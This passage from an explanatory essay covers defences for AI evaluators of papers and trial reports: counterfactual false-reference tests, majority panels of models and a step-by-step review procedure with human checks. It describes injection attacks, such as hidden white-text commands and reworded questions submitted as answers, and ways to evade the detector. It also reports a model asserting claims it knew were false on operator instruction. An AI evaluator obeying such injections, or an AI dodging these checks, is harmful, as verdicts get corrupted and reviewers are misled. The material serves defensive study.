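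These tests mostly counted harmful actions such as leaking data, and none measured changed verdicts. Models may have learned to treat such harmful actions with particular suspicion. Awarding a paper two extra points looks harmless by comparison, so evaluators could be easier to manipulate than these results indicate. However, Claude Opus 4.5 hardly reacted to simple commands in the Wharton grading experiment, and it is older than most of the models in the table.

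Even a low success rate for injections matters when there are many submissions. If 1% of 20,000 papers contain an injection, a 10% success rate changes about 20 verdicts and a 2.4% rate changes about five.

Training models to resist hidden instructions requires nothing of the operator beyond choosing a good model. But ICML's traps for reviewers who used AI worked only because models obeyed hidden instructions, so such traps will become less useful as models get better at resisting those instructions.

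Training against injection also doesn't protect readers from a dishonest operator. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had become more likely to follow operators' instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

### Marking an answer against a false reference

Some evaluators mark answers against a reference answer. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect attacks on these evaluators. The evaluator marks each answer against the true reference, then again against a false one, such as "Penguin" in place of the name of a singer's backing group. A correct answer should pass the true reference and fail the false one. An answer that passes both is probably an attack, because the verdict didn't depend on the reference.

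The test targets "blind attacks", which an attacker can write without knowing the true answer. Formally, the verdict *V* under a blind attack is independent of the true answer *a*, given the question *q* and the submitted answer *s*.

Direct commands had little effect in early trials, so the researchers instead tested 600 questions with an attack that submitted a reworded version of the question as the answer, such as "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" Under ordinary marking, this attack succeeded against GPT-4o 95.8% of the time and against the reasoning model o1 99.8% of the time. With the false reference added, GPT-4o correctly classified 96.3% of all submissions as right answers, wrong answers or attacks, and o1 correctly classified 99.1%.

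This protection required a second round of marking and made some models reject more correct answers. GPT-4o accepted 94.7% of correct answers, down from 97.8%, while o1's rate did not fall. Weak models did badly, with Llama 3.1 8B accepting only 20.2%, down from 89.3%.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The ordinary marking instructions told the evaluator to award the mark if the submission "aligns with the question", and a reworded question plainly does. The instructions for the false reference even told it to award the mark for a paraphrase of the question. The evaluators may have been following their operator's badly worded instructions both times, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden commands.

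The idea is still sound, although an attacker who knows about the test can try to evade it. A hidden command could tell the evaluator to award the mark only if the reference is a plausible answer to the question. With "Penguin" as the false reference, the evaluator would withhold the mark and the attack would go undetected. A more believable false reference would make the test harder to evade.

A review of a trial has no reference answer, but an operator can apply the same idea to the data. The operator keeps the supplier's prose, replaces the results with ones that show no effect, and runs the evaluator again. If the verdict is still favourable, it didn't depend on the results. Someone has to prepare the altered copy carefully, because otherwise the evaluator may react only to the contradiction between the prose and the table.

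### When attackers adapt

Defences generally do worse once attackers know about them and can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so some cases were evidently much harder to break than others.

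A supplier limited to one submission can still test many versions beforehand against the same public model and submit only the one that works. An operator can make this harder by keeping its exact instructions private and not announcing which model it uses.

Waiting for the next model might also help. If a journal used a model released after its submission deadline, authors could not tune their papers against it. The abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues tuned against smaller models generally succeeded less often with stronger ones. Thomas and colleagues tested only researchers' own prompts and settings, so it is uncertain how well waiting would work against suppliers. An attack that works on many models would still get through.

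OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. Operators should therefore plan for some injections to succeed.

### Panels of several models

Using several models as judges and taking the majority verdict helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a manipulation fools each of three judges 20% of the time, independently. It fools exactly two of them with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the rate of a single judge. With five independent judges, it would be wrong 5.8% of the time.

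If the same manipulations fool all three judges, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more judges changes nothing. Most real panels probably fall between this case and full independence. Suppose 10% of manipulations fool every judge, and the rest fool each judge independently, just often enough to keep the individual rate at 20%. A panel of three is then wrong about 13.1% of the time, and no larger panel can get below 10%.

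Different judges often make the same errors. The China label lowered agreement in all four models that Germani and Spitale tested. The reworded questions fooled GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1 more than 95% of the time each. Selection causes an error that all judges share, because they see the same incomplete table. A panel can even be easier to fool than a single judge. If a manipulation fools each of three judges 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time.

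Models from different companies, given differently worded instructions, are more likely to fail independently than three runs of one model. The operator can also send a case to a person whenever any judge objects, instead of following the majority. If three independent judges are each fooled 20% of the time, a manipulation would then get past all of them only 0.8% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly objects to 10% of honest reports, a person would have to read 27% of the honest reports. AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar each, so at that price the human reading would cost far more than the extra models.

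### One procedure for a trial report

Suppose the sleep trial's supplier submits a report with one significant result, an enthusiastic covering note and a line hidden in white text. An operator could combine the protections as follows.

1. Before any reports arrive, a person writes the question, the decision rule and the conditions for sending a case to human review. The supplement will count as effective only if the registered main outcome improves with a p-value below 0.05. *Needs a person.*
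2. Someone finds the trial's registry entry and checks that it predates the first participant. It names total sleep time as the main outcome and lists 19 others. *Needs a person and outside data.*
3. A program compares the registry's list with the report and finds 19 outcomes missing. The operator asks the supplier for those results and the raw data. If the supplier refuses, the verdict is that the report doesn't show an effect, and the procedure ends. *Needs outside data.*
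4. A program compares the page images with the extracted text and finds the white line. A person checks where it came from, saves a copy as evidence and removes it. *Needs a person if anything differs.*
5. A program runs the registered analysis on the raw data. Total sleep time has a p-value of 0.41, and only the time taken to fall asleep is below 0.05. *Uses the outside data from step 3.*
6. A program applies the decision rule, and the answer is no. *Needs neither.*
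7. The operator removes the names and the covering note, adds the full table, and gives the report to three evaluators from different companies. Each answers whether the trial shows that the supplement improves sleep and, in a fresh context, whether it fails to show this. They then judge a copy in which the results show a strong effect on total sleep time, where the answers should reverse. *Needs neither, unless the answers conflict.*
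8. A person compares the evaluators' answers with the result of the rule, checks any disagreement against the data, and signs the verdict. *Needs a person.*

In this case, the rule settles the main question before any language model reads the report. The evaluators are more useful for questions the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the team measured total sleep time the way it had registered, or whether the conclusions go beyond the results.

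Most of the expense is in finding the registry entry, obtaining the data and paying people to read. An operator with thousands of reports could run the automatic comparisons on all of them and choose one in ten at random for the full procedure. If the full procedure always exposed cheating and nothing else did, cheaters would lose on average once the penalty was more than nine times the gain.
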